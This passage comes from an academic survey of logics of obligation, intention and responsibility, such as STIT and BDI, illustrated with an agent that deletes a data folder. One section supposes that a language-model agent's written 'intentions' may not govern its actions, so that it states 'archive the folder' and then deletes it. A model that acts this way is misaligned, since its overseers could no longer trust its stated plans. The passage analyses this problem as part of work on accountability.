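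The probabilities are also conditional on the action, so the expected-utility ought can conflict with the subjective ought. Suppose that deleting is worth 2 and archiving 1 if there is a duplicate, and that both are worth 0 if there isn't. Deleting is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent subjectively ought to delete. But suppose it thinks a duplicate is 20 per cent likely if it deletes and 90 per cent likely if it archives, perhaps because it takes its own caution as a sign that the company is careful. Deleting then has an expected utility of 0.4 and archiving 0.9, so in the expected-utility sense it ought to archive, even though archiving cannot create a duplicate. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a case with the same values to show that a subjective ought does not imply an expected-utility ought.

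### Guilty states of mind as ways of breaking a rule

Broersen defines obligation in terms of violations instead of ranking actions. He adapts a method that Paul Bartha brought to STIT, adding a sentence V, which means that a violation has occurred. An agent has an obligation if it is settled that failing to meet it brings about V. Broersen obtains five kinds of obligation by changing what counts as failure. Actions in his logic take effect at the next moment, so [a]Xφ means that the agent's choice guarantees φ at that moment.

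- O: □(¬[a]Xφ → [a]XV). The agent breaks the rule if it does not guarantee φ.
- O′: □([a]X¬φ → [a]XV). The agent breaks the rule if it guarantees that φ is false.
- OK: □(¬K[a]Xφ → [a]XV). The agent breaks the rule if it does not knowingly guarantee φ.
- OK′: □(K¬[a]Xφ → [a]XV). The agent breaks the rule if it knows that it is not guaranteeing φ.
- OK″: □(K[a]X¬φ → [a]XV). The agent breaks the rule if it knowingly guarantees that φ is false.

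Broersen identifies O and O′ with strict liability, which the Model Penal Code calls absolute liability, because neither mentions knowledge. OK represents recklessness and OK″ represents knowing wrongdoing. OK′ lies between them and has no counterpart in the Code. Broersen takes this as evidence that legal categories could be finer than they are.

Let φ be "the data survive". Archiving the folder never breaks any of the five rules. The table shows which rules the agent breaks by deleting the folder.

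| Rule | Variant A | Original case | Variant B, only copy | Variant B, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O (strict liability) | Broken | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| O′ (strict liability) | Broken | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| OK (recklessness) | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| OK′ (in between) | Broken | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| OK″ (knowing) | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |

In the original case, the results are the same whether or not the backup program copies the folder. Under O, an agent that deletes the folder breaks the rule even if the data survive, because Broersen holds that agents do not meet their obligations by having others do the work.

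### Legal distinctions the formulas miss

The formula for recklessness is too broad. In law, a strict liability offence covers everyone the same offence would cover if it required recklessness, and others too. In Broersen's logic, recklessness covers more cases than strict liability, because an agent that knowingly guarantees φ also guarantees φ, so anyone who breaks O also breaks OK. In the last column of the table, an agent that deleted a duplicate has broken only OK, although nobody lost anything.

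Counting a violation only when the data are actually lost does not help. If they are lost, the agent did not guarantee their survival, so it did not knowingly guarantee it either. Every loss would then count as reckless, and the rule would amount to strict liability. The difficulty arises because OK refers to a lack of knowledge, whereas the law's reckless person is aware of a risk. The difference is hard to see in S5, where agents always know what they do not know.

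The expected-utility ought comes closer, because it shows when a risk is not worth taking. With the values in variant B, a risk of loss above 1/11 outweighs the benefit of freeing space. An agent that puts the risk at 30 per cent and deletes the folder anyway therefore breaks an obligation it knows it has. But that breach need not be the gross departure from law-abiding conduct that the Code requires.

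Purpose has no formula, and Broersen includes negligence under strict liability because in both cases the agent can be liable whatever it knew. But the two can lead to different verdicts. Suppose an administrator finds what looks like a duplicate of the folder, tests it carefully and deletes the original, but the duplicate has a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The administrator is liable under a strict rule but was not negligent. A logic could capture negligence by replacing the agent's knowledge with what a reasonable person in its position would have known, but someone would have to specify what that is.

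Under O′, OK′ and OK″, separate duties do not always combine into one. Suppose an agent has an OK″ duty to preserve each of two folders, and it runs a command that it knows will destroy one of them, but it does not know which. It breaks neither duty, because it does not knowingly destroy either folder. But it would break a single OK″ duty to preserve both. Whether an agent violated a company's rules can therefore depend on their wording.

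None of the five formulas requires the agent to know the rule, so all of them follow the legal principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Broersen also gives versions for when such ignorance does excuse, by replacing [a]XV with K[a]XV. For example, the knowing version becomes:

□(K[a]X¬φ → K[a]XV)

An agent under this obligation knows that it commits a violation when it knowingly destroys the data. If it has never heard of the company's seven-year retention rule, it is not under this obligation, but it may still be under OK″.

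A guilty act must also be voluntary. A man who is thrown off a building and kills a passer-by by landing on them has committed no guilty act, even if he knew that he would hit them. Deliberative STIT captures this because the collision was already settled. Broersen also argues that voluntary action requires knowledge. In his example, a train passenger who doesn't know that they carry a fatal disease infects the person in the next seat. The carrier could have sat elsewhere, but Broersen concludes that they committed no guilty act.

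This requirement would leave little room for strict liability, which is supposed to apply even to people who do not know what they are causing. It also goes beyond the Code's list of involuntary acts, which covers reflexes, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and other movements that are not a product of the person's effort or determination. Choosing a seat is none of these, so the law can treat the passenger's act as voluntary and still excuse them because they did not know about the disease. An administrator who deletes the only copy in variant B also acts voluntarily, and their ignorance affects which state of mind they had.

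### Whether the agent could have complied

An agent cannot have broken a duty that it never had, and on many views it has no duty to do what it cannot do. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten readings of the principle that "ought implies can". Three of them give different verdicts in the original disk example:

- Possibility: if a ought to see to φ, then φ is possible (◇φ).
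- Ability: if a ought to see to φ, then a has an action that guarantees φ (◇[a]φ).
- Control: if a ought to see to φ, then a has an action that guarantees φ and another that guarantees its opposite (◇[a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ).

Suppose a privacy rule requires the agent to erase the data. The data are gone at (delete, skip), so erasure is possible, but the agent cannot guarantee it because the backup program may copy the folder. On the possibility reading, the agent can have this duty and break it by archiving the folder. On the ability reading, which Horty's logic implies, the agent has no duty to guarantee erasure, although it could still have a duty to try.

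Suppose a rule requires the agent to preserve the data. The agent can do so by archiving the folder, so on the ability reading it can have this duty. On the control reading it has no such duty, because it cannot guarantee that the data are lost, and it therefore does nothing wrong by deleting the folder. In variant A the agent can guarantee either result, so it can have the duty. The control reading thus implies that adding a backup program removes the agent's duty to preserve the data, which is hard to accept.

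Another reading avoids this by requiring only that the agent can guarantee φ and that φ could also turn out false. It still excludes obligations to bring about what is inevitable, which Horty's logic allows. Van Berkel and Lyon show which readings commit a person to which others. For example, anyone who accepts the ability reading must also accept the possibility reading. They do not argue for a particular reading.

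Two weaker readings require only that what an agent ought to do ought to be possible for it. Suppose the company has not given the agent permission to archive folders, and its only action is to delete. The agent can still have a duty to preserve the data on these readings, but it has none on the ability reading, and any blame for the loss would then have to fall on whoever withheld the permission. None of the ten readings mentions knowledge, so they do not solve the €0 puzzle, where the agent has a winning action but cannot identify it.

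### Who holds a duty, and when

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld analysed legal relations into pairs such as claims and duties. A client's claim that the agent preserve the data is the same relation as the agent's duty to the client to preserve it. Rong and Ding write both as O_a[a]φ. Their models mark some of each agent's actions as allowed, rather than deriving duties from values, and O_aφ is true when every allowed action guarantees φ.

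Hohfeld also described powers, which are abilities to change legal relations. Rong and Ding write agent b's power as ◇[b]Xψ, where ψ describes someone's duties. For example, a person offered a phone at a certain price has the power to accept. Accepting gives the buyer a duty to pay and the seller a duty to hand over the phone.

The timing matters because, in this logic, what an agent ought to do at a moment is already settled at that moment. Suppose a manager can waive the rule that the agent must preserve the data. If the agent deletes the folder at the same moment as the manager waives the rule, the agent still breaks the rule, but it doesn't if it deletes the folder one moment later.

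This formula for power covers only what someone is physically able to do. A manager who is locked out of the company system may have the authority to waive the rule, but under the formula they have no power to do so. Rong and Ding suggest using □G([b]φ → Xψ) instead, where G means "now and at all future times". The new formula means that whenever b sees to φ, ψ is true at the next moment. The locked-out manager can satisfy it, but so can an employee with no authority who will never be able to send a waiver, because the formula is automatically true if b never sees to φ.

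The logic also leaves out two things that an investigator may need. O_a shows who has a duty but not to whom they owe it, so the formula does not show whether the agent wronged the client or the company. Rong and Ding considered adding a second subscript for this, but decided against it because they had no rules for combining duties to different people into a single overall duty. They also do not explain how duties persist. If the agent had a duty to preserve the data on Monday, it does not follow that it still had that duty on Tuesday, even if nobody had waived it. The "until" operator can express a duty to keep the folder until the retention period ends, but the investigator has to add that duty to the model.

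## Intention as commitment in belief-desire-intention logics

BDI logics can express that the disk agent intended to destroy the data, which none of the formulas so far can do. They treat an intention as a commitment, a state that the agent keeps until it has a suitable reason to give it up.

### Bratman's planning theory

The idea that intention is a commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In the 1970s, several philosophers held that intending to do something is just having certain desires and beliefs about it. Bratman rejected this view in *Two Faces of Intention* because people often settle in advance what they will do. An agent may want free space and believe that deleting a folder would provide it, yet not have decided whether to delete the folder or ask for a larger disk. Once it intends to delete the folder, it has settled the question.

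*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans that shape later reasoning. Suppose the disk agent decides at nine o'clock to delete the folder at noon. It now has to work out how to do this, including which command to use and whether it has permission. It can ignore options that conflict with the plan, such as scheduling an afternoon job that needs the folder. It also stops weighing deletion against archiving every few minutes. A mere desire has none of these effects, and an agent can have conflicting desires without being irrational.

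Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that agents with limited computing power need to commit to plans because the world can change while they deliberate. Plans should also leave details open. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open, since one could use a credit card.

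Their design for a planning agent, later known as IRMA, has separate stores for beliefs, desires, adopted plans and known recipes for action. A filter discards options that conflict with the adopted plans, but an override can let some of them through for deliberation. Suppose the disk agent learns at eleven that someone has switched off the backup service. Archiving conflicts with its plan to delete, so it will consider archiving only if this news triggers the override. If the override is not sensitive enough, the agent could destroy the only copy, but an override triggered by every piece of news would defeat the purpose of planning. The designer sets this sensitivity, so a failure to reconsider may be the designer's fault even if the agent's intention was harmless.

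In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani points out that some failures are unavoidable, because the override has to use fewer resources than deliberation and so cannot perfectly predict what deliberation would conclude. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no resources. For the disk agent, one such respect might be whether an option keeps at least one copy of the data.

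Philosophers still disagree about whether intentions ultimately consist of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this matters little for artificial agents, because intentions have a distinct role in the architecture either way. An investigator can likewise ask whether any state of the system played that role.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned part of Bratman's theory into a logic in 1990. They did not add a basic operator for intention but defined it from belief, goals and time. Their possible worlds are single timelines, unlike the branching trees of STIT, and an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the rest of the construction:

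1. The agent chooses some of the worlds it considers possible. Its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen worlds.
2. An achievement goal is a goal that φ will be true later, held by an agent that believes φ is false now.
3. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent will not drop until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
4. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that it was about to do it.

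In symbols, where "?" tests whether a condition is true and ";" means "followed by", the last step is:

INTEND a = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

The belief condition excludes lucky accidents. If the agent intends to delete a folder at noon but deletes it at eleven by mistyping another command, it has not carried out its intention.

The definition for intending a result is similar. The agent must have a persistent goal of having done something that produces the result, while believing that it was about to do something that would produce it. The result must also not come about in a way that the agent's chosen worlds ruled out. This definition is stricter than the Model Penal Code's definition of purpose. The distant gunman who hopes to kill but expects to miss has not fulfilled an intention to kill in Cohen and Levesque's sense, even if his shot kills, because he did not believe that it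 would.

*Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh, 1991) also criticises the rule for dropping goals, using the example of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises he does not want to endure the training. He has not reached Mars and does not think it impossible, so the definition does not allow him to drop the goal. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to give up an intention when its reason for adopting it no longer applies. This would let a disk agent drop its goal if its manager withdrew the request for space, but it would not let Joe drop his, because his reason for going was to appear in the history books and he still wants that.

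Singh rejects a weaker rule, under which agents keep an intention only as long as it is worth pursuing. An agent that checked this at every moment could do whatever was best each time, so it would have no use for intentions. He proposes instead that an agent decide in advance how much effort an intention deserves, based on its expected benefit, and reconsider it only after putting in well over that amount or running out of safe, low-effort methods.

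Singh later found a problem with repeated actions. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes it has not yet achieved that goal. An agent that has just run the command "delete the oldest file" therefore cannot intend to have run it, and cannot intentionally run it again straight away. Creel and colleagues try to solve this by tying each intended action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack can then intend every stroke of the axe, because each is meant to make a deeper cut than the last.

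### Rao and Georgeff's three relations

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude with its own accessibility relation. An agent believes what is true in all its belief worlds, and its goals and intentions are defined the same way over its goal worlds and intention worlds. Each world is a tree whose branches represent available courses of action, while differences between worlds represent uncertainty about the facts. In variant B, the agent has one belief world where the folder is the only copy and another where it is a duplicate. Both worlds have a branch for deleting the folder and a branch for archiving it.

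A condition called strong realism links the three relations. Every belief world must contain a goal world as a sub-world, meaning the same tree with some branches possibly removed, and every goal world must contain an intention world in the same way. When the agent in variant B commits itself to deletion, it removes the archiving branch from both trees. Strong realism implies:

- INTEND(optional φ) → GOAL(optional φ)
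- GOAL(optional φ) → BEL(optional φ)

Here "optional" means that φ is true on at least one branch. An agent that intends a result must therefore believe that it can happen, but need not believe that it will. On this account, the distant gunman can intend to kill, which fits the Code's definition of purpose better.

Another axiom implies that if an agent intends to perform a basic action now, it does so, although the attempt may fail. The reverse does not hold, because an agent can do things it does not intend.

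### When to give up an intention

Rao and Georgeff leave persistence out of the definition of intention and add it through separate axioms, so a designer can choose how persistent an agent should be. They describe three strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while the intended result remains one of its goals.

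Suppose the disk agent intends to free space by deleting the folder, and one of three things happens first.

| | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone locks the folder permanently | Keeps the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| The manager withdraws the request, and the agent no longer has a reason to free space | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Can drop it |
| The agent learns that no backup exists | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Can drop it |

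Under strong realism, an agent must believe that what it intends is possible, so a blindly committed agent cannot accept that the folder is permanently locked. It has to keep believing that it can succeed. Single-minded commitment avoids this problem but is still dangerous in the last case, because the news about the backup does not make deletion impossible. Rao and Georgeff also suggest mixed strategies, such as being open-minded about ends but single-minded about the means to them.

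Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, provided that agents never keep an intention forever. If its beliefs are always true, it will actually succeed. They concede that the proof does not depend on the agent acting on its intentions. Singh raised a similar objection to a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's, which implied that an improbable result could come about just because a suitable agent was committed to it. Rao and Georgeff therefore prove a further theorem for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs as they act.

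### Intending the filling without the pain

A patient may intend to have a tooth filled and believe it will hurt without intending the pain. The pain is a foreseen side effect, like the deaths of Wilma's other ninety-eight victims.

Bratman's theory explains the difference by what the patient does. She looks for a dentist, avoids appointments that clash with the filling, and tries again if the dentist is ill. She does not look for ways to feel pain, and if the filling is painless she has not failed at anything. The two administrators in variant A differ in the same way. The one who wants to destroy the records will search for other copies, while the one who only wants space has no reason to.

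A person who decides carefully, however, will weigh the filling and the pain together and choose the whole package. If people intend everything they decide on, the patient intends the pain after all. Rozeboom explains in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that Bratman avoids this conclusion by denying that people intend everything they decide on, whereas Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that people decide on the whole package.

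Cohen and Levesque's logic only partly blocks the inference from intending the filling to intending the pain. An agent's chosen worlds are all worlds it considers possible, so its goals include everything it believes will happen. Pain is therefore one of the patient's goals, but it need not be a persistent goal, which she would keep until she believed either that she was in pain or that she never would be. If she learns that the dentist may use an anaesthetic, some of her chosen worlds become painless, and she drops the goal without holding either belief.

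Rao and Georgeff object that this fails if the patient always believes that the filling will hurt. In variant A, an agent that never doubts that deletion will destroy the data keeps the loss as a goal until it has deleted the folder, just as if it had wanted the loss. The definition also makes an agent's present intentions depend on what it learns later. Two agents might have the same beliefs and goals on Monday and both plan to delete the folder on Wednesday. If one of them reads on Tuesday that a backup may exist, then under the definition only the other had a persistent goal on Monday of losing the data.

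In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, an agent that intends φ and believes that φ leads to ψ need not intend ψ, however firm or lasting the belief. Every belief world must contain an intention world, but there can also be intention worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible. For the agent in variant A, one of these could be a world where it deletes the folder and the data survive. An agent intends only what is true in all its intention worlds, so this agent would not intend the loss of the data.

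This permits the right answer but does not determine it. A modeller can represent an administrator who wants to destroy the records by leaving out the extra world. The logic has no rule for when to include that world, so the modeller must already know whether the administrator intended the loss.

The block also covers only implications that the agent merely believes. If the agent intends both φ and φ → ψ, it intends ψ. Like the operators for knowledge and obligation, INTEND is closed under logical consequence, so an agent that intends to delete the folder also intends to either delete the folder or reformat the disk.

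### The case for hyperintensional intention

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a logic of intention should not even imply that an agent who intends something also intends whatever is equivalent to it. In their main example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50 per cent. By accepting treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance. The two descriptions are true in exactly the same worlds, so only a hyperintensional operator can distinguish them.

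They explain such cases by a control constraint, under which people can intend only what they believe they control. The patient controls whether his chances improve but cannot remove the remaining risk.

Khaitovich and Özgün's logic builds on a theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, who treat an intention as an answer to the question of what to do and represent that question by dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Khaitovich and Özgün object that this still fails to distinguish some things an agent intends from things it does not. For example, a ticket clerk who hands over a ticket for train (2;13) knows that the train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to supply a ticket with the right number and gives no thought to the platform or the time. But the train number is equivalent to the platform and time together, so dividing up the worlds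 cannot separate them.

They therefore treat decision problems as basic objects and specify which sentences count as at least partial solutions to each. An agent intends φ when both of these conditions hold:

- φ is true in every world where the agent's intentions are satisfied.
- φ is a partial solution to the problem the agent is solving.

An agent that intends two things still intends both together, and it cannot intend both φ and its negation. It intends a necessary consequence of what it intends only if that consequence also belongs to its problem. An agent that intends to delete the folder therefore no longer automatically intends "delete the folder or reformat the disk", because reformatting may not belong to its problem.

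Suppose the disk agent's problem is how to free 50 gigabytes. Deleting the folder solves it, but "the data are gone" is not part of the problem, so the agent in variant A does not intend the loss. An administrator whose problem is how to get rid of incriminating records does intend it. The control constraint cannot explain this difference, since both can guarantee or prevent the loss. As with the ticket clerk, the explanation must be that the loss is relevant only to the administrator's problem.

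The weakness is that someone must identify the problem. An administrator could claim that the problem was only how to make the folder unreadable and that losing its contents was a side effect. The logic has no rule for rejecting such a narrow description, so a court would need other evidence of what the administrator was trying to do.

### Looking up an intention

BDI programs avoid some of these difficulties by storing intentions explicitly. *Planning Agents* names PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, as the first implemented BDI architecture. AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao introduced in 1996, works similarly. A programmer writes initial beliefs and a library of plans, each with a trigger, conditions for its use, and a list of steps. When an event such as a request for space occurs, the interpreter finds the plans that fit the event and the agent's current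 beliefs, and selects one, which becomes an intention. If one of its steps is a subgoal, the interpreter selects a plan for that too and places it on top of the first, so an intention is a stack of unfinished plans.

If the disk agent in variant A worked like this, its stack just before the deletion might have "free 50 gigabytes" at the bottom and "delete the folder" on top. "Destroy the data" would not be on the stack, so the side effect would be easy to distinguish from the agent's end and means. A stack is also not closed under logical consequence, because it contains only what the interpreter has put there. However, it does not show which consequences the agent should be regarded as intending. Khaitovich and Özgün similarly object that logics that restrict intention by arbitrary rules can block reasonable inferences along with bad ones.

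Looking up an intention has other limits. The programmer chooses a plan's label, so a plan called "tidy up" could contain a command that wipes the disk. Many BDI programs also store a goal as a trigger for plans without describing the state that would count as success, so the record may not show what the agent was trying to achieve. A programmer who wants to destroy evidence could write a plan that deletes incriminating folders whenever space runs low. The agent's stack would then contain only "free space" and "delete the folder", and only the programmer would have the intention to destroy evidence.

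The interpreter removes an intention once the agent has carried it out, so an investigator who arrives later needs a log. Cranefield and Oren (2026) note in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that an agent that may later have to account for its actions may need to decide what information to preserve. For a BDI agent, a useful log would include the plan it selected, the alternatives it passed over, and the beliefs that made each plan applicable.

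### BDI agents that contain a language model

If a designer adds a language model to a BDI architecture, whether look-up still works depends on what the model does. If the model only helps write the plan library before the agent starts, as a human programmer would, an ordinary interpreter still selects and runs the plans, and its stack remains a reliable record.

If the model chooses between plans while the agent is running, the stack still shows which plan the agent adopted, provided the interpreter carries out only what is on the stack. But an investigator can no longer learn why the agent adopted that plan by reading the selection rules, as with a conventional interpreter, because the choice comes from the model's trained weights. The stack can also contain too little detail. If it contains only "free 50 gigabytes" and the model generates the individual commands, the decision to delete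 a particular folder was never stored as an intention.

In a third design, the model writes its own "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" as text, then generates the next command with that text in its input. No interpreter forces the command to follow from the text, even though the headings look like those of a BDI agent. The model might write "archive the folder" and then issue a command that deletes it. The text therefore records only a stated plan, like the reasons a language-model agent may print before it acts.

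Bratman's theory suggests testing whether an agent's stored intention guides what it does. If someone changes the text from "delete the folder" to "archive the folder" and leaves everything else the same, the agent's commands should change accordingly. The stored intention should also make the agent look for ways to carry it out and pass over conflicting options, and it should survive minor distractions. If editing the text makes no difference to what the agent does, the text does not play the role of an intention, even if it is labeled as one.

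## One logic for agency, knowledge, intention and obligation

BDI logics represent what an agent is committed to, but they have no choice cells, so they cannot express whether the agent's action guaranteed a result regardless of what others did. Basic STIT logic can express this but leaves out intention. In 2023, Ramírez Abarca combined agency, knowledge, intention and obligation in one STIT logic, called intentional epistemic act-utilitarian stit theory (IEAUST). It contains formulas for each category of responsibility and for how much blame an agent deserves.

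### How intention entered STIT logic

In *From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* (2008), Semmling and Wansing added BDI logic's operators for belief, desire and intention to deliberative STIT. Their semantics allows an agent to have conflicting desires.

Bentzen represented purpose by marking some of an action's possible outcomes as intended. In the original disk example, deletion has two possible outcomes, because the backup program may copy the folder or skip it. An agent that trusts the program intends the first, and a saboteur intends the second. In variant A, deletion has only one outcome, in which space is free and the data are gone, so marking outcomes as intended cannot distinguish an agent that wants space from one that wants to destroy records.

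Broersen's logic of guilty minds did not include purpose. He added it in *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) by distinguishing what an agent does, [a]φ, from what it knowingly does, K[a]φ, and what it intentionally does, I[a]φ. He argued that if an agent knows φ will be true whatever it does, it cannot avoid intending φ, and IEAUST has an axiom to this effect.

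Broersen also held that people know what they are doing when they act intentionally. Ramírez Abarca disagrees, citing two studies by Vekony, Mele and Rose of 250 people each. In one scenario, lightning strikes the building just as a basketball player releases the ball, so he never learns that the shot went in. Most participants judged that he made the shot intentionally but unknowingly. IEAUST therefore allows intentional action without knowledge, although its definition of motivational responsibility requires both intention and knowledge.

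In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (2014), Lorini, Longin and Mayor analysed how agents hold themselves and others responsible. Their logic combines STIT with knowledge before, during and after a choice, but has no intention operator. They connected judgements of responsibility with guilt, pride, moral approval and moral disapproval, and extended the analysis to collective guilt. Ramírez Abarca follows them in requiring that a responsible agent could have avoided the outcome.

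### Intentions as open sets

IEAUST has the operators □, [a] and K, an operator I for intention, and two operators for obligation. ⊙[a]φ means that the agent objectively ought to see to φ, and ⊙ˢ[a]φ means that it subjectively ought to. The intentions are those an agent has when it acts, and they concern what is possible at that moment.

To define them, start with the agent's *ex ante* information set, which contains every index the agent cannot rule out before it chooses. A topology on this set is a collection of its subsets, called open sets. The collection must include the whole set and the empty set, the union of any of its members, and the intersection of any two. Each non-empty open set represents an intention, and the clause for I is:

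Iφ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at every index in some non-empty open set of the agent's topology at m/h.

Ramírez Abarca adds two conditions. Any two non-empty open sets must overlap, so an agent cannot intend both φ and ¬φ. The topology must also be the same throughout the *ex ante* information set, so an agent always knows what it intends before it chooses.

In a finite model, such as any of the disk examples, the first condition implies that the intersection of all the non-empty open sets is itself a non-empty open set. We can call this set the agent's target. The agent intends φ exactly when φ is true throughout the target.

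In the original case, an agent that only wants to free space has the target {(delete, copy), (delete, skip)}. An agent that also wants the data to survive has the target {(delete, copy)}, and a saboteur has the target {(delete, skip)}. If φ is "the data are lost", Iφ is true for the saboteur, but I[a]φ is false because deletion does not guarantee the loss. Ramírez Abarca separates intending that something happens from intending to do it oneself. For example, a dictator may want a neighbouring country bombed but not intend to press the button.

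### Six formulas for responsibility

Each of Broersen's three categories has an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions.

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ |
| Informational | K[a]φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ |
| Motivational | K[a]φ ∧ I[a]φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ | φ ∧ K¬[a]¬φ ∧ I¬[a]¬φ ∧ ◇K[a]¬φ |

The last part of every formula requires that the agent could have prevented φ. In every row except the causal one, the agent must also have been able to do so knowingly. Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. In every row, the active form implies the passive one.

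Suppose the agent deletes the folder to free space, so that its target contains every index where it deletes. Its responsibility for the loss is then:

| | Variant A | Original case, (delete, skip) | Variant B, only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, active | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal, passive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informational, active | Yes | No | No |
| Informational, passive | Yes | Yes | No |
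| Motivational, active | Yes | No | No |
| Motivational, passive | Yes | Yes | No |

In the original case, the agent has passive motivational responsibility although it did not intend the loss. The formula requires only that it intended not to guarantee the data's survival. Deletion never guarantees the data's survival, so any agent that intends to delete meets this condition. An agent that hopes the backup program will copy the folder therefore has the same responsibility as a saboteur who hopes the program will not. The language of IEAUST can distinguish them, since Iφ is true only for the saboteur, but none of the six formulas contains Iφ.

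Variant B has the opposite problem. Suppose a saboteur deletes a folder hoping that it is the only copy of the data, and it is. The saboteur intends to destroy the data and succeeds, but does not know that the deletion will destroy it, so under Variant B the saboteur is only causally responsible. The 2022 version by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen handles this case better because it defines active motivational responsibility as I[a]φ, without requiring knowledge.

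### Why the agent intends every side effect it is sure of

The table also gives the agent in variant A active motivational responsibility for the loss, although it deleted the folder only to free space. This follows from two axioms:

- □Kφ → Iφ. An agent intends whatever it knows will be true regardless of its choice.
- I(φ → ψ) → (Iφ → Iψ). This is the distribution axiom for intention.

Let s be "space is free" and φ be "the data are lost". The derivation is:

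1. □K(s → φ). Before it chooses, the agent knows that if space is freed, the data will be lost.
2. I(s → φ), from line 1 and the first axiom.
3. Is, because the agent intends to free space.
4. Iφ, from lines 2 and 3 and the distribution axiom.

Replacing s with [a]s and φ with [a]φ gives I[a]φ, which means the agent intends to be the one that destroys the data. The agent also knows that it is destroying the data and could knowingly have archived them, so it meets every condition for active motivational responsibility.

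A modeller cannot avoid this result by choosing a different topology. In variant A, the *ex ante* information set has only two indices, one for deleting and one for archiving, so the target can be deletion, archiving or both. If the target is deletion, the agent intends everything that deletion brings about. If it is both, the agent does not even intend to free space. An administrator who wants space and one who wants to destroy incriminating records must therefore have the same intentions in this model. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a modeller could distinguish the two by adding an intention world where the folder is deleted and the data survive. IEAUST rules this out because an agent's intentions can contain only situations it considers possible.

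Ramírez Abarca accepts the result for agents that are rational and logically omniscient. He doubts that a patient who is certain that a filling cannot happen without pain can intend the filling without intending the pain. For unpersuaded readers, he defines deliberative intention as Iφ ∧ ¬□Kφ, which excludes whatever the agent already knew would happen regardless of its choice. This helps only with unavoidable side effects. If the disk will make a noise whatever the agent does, the agent does not deliberatively intend the noise. But the agent in variant A could have prevented the loss, so it still deliberatively intends the loss.

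The result creates a problem for one of Ramírez Abarca's own examples. A terrorist threatens to shoot a driver's family unless the driver keeps going through a crossing full of schoolchildren. Ramírez Abarca classifies the driver as acting knowingly but not intentionally, and so as less blameworthy than someone who runs the children down on purpose. But if the driver intends to save the family and knows that they will survive only if the car keeps going, then by the same derivation the driver intends to keep going. Ramírez Abarca's classification therefore holds only if the driver does not intend to save the family.

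The derivation requires certainty. If the agent in variant A could not rule out a hidden backup, however unlikely, line 1 would be false and the agent could intend to free space without intending the loss. Likewise, if on every history in the model where the bomb kills Wilma's two targets it also kills everyone else on board, she intends all one hundred deaths. If the modeller adds a history where one of the others survives, she need not intend that person's death. Whether an agent intended a harm can therefore depend on whether the modeller included a remote possibility, which has little to do with the agent's purpose.

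### When the only alternative was a gamble

Deliberative STIT requires only that the outcome was avoidable, ◇¬φ, while IEAUST sets the stronger condition that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite, ◇[a]¬φ. Ramírez Abarca calls this policy "leniency on blameworthy agents".

Suppose the agent in variant A cannot archive the folder and can only delete it or leave it on an old disk that has a one in a thousand chance of failing overnight. It deletes the folder, knowing that this will destroy the data. It deliberatively sees to the loss, because the data would have survived on some histories. But leaving the folder alone would not have guaranteed that the data survived, so ◇[a]¬φ is false. All six formulas include or imply this condition, so the agent is not responsible for the loss in any of the six senses, even if it deleted the folder to destroy evidence. In practice, few safe alternatives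 are completely reliable, so this exemption could cover most real cases.

The same problem arises with the two companies that each dumped enough pollutant to kill the fish. Neither company alone could have prevented the deaths, so neither is responsible under IEAUST, even passively.

Ramírez Abarca uses a version of the €0 coin puzzle to acknowledge that the policy may be too lenient. A gambler who declines to bet knows he will win nothing. He is not informationally responsible for this, because he had no way of knowingly winning, even though he would have had a chance of winning if he had bet.

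The strong condition is included mainly because it makes active responsibility imply passive responsibility, which simplifies the system. Ramírez Abarca invites readers to try weaker conditions, but some are too weak. If passive causal responsibility were φ ∧ ◇¬φ, every agent would be responsible for every avoidable outcome, even a printer with no choices. The 2022 version has no condition about alternatives, so its formula for passive causal responsibility, φ ∧ ¬[a]¬φ, is equivalent to φ.

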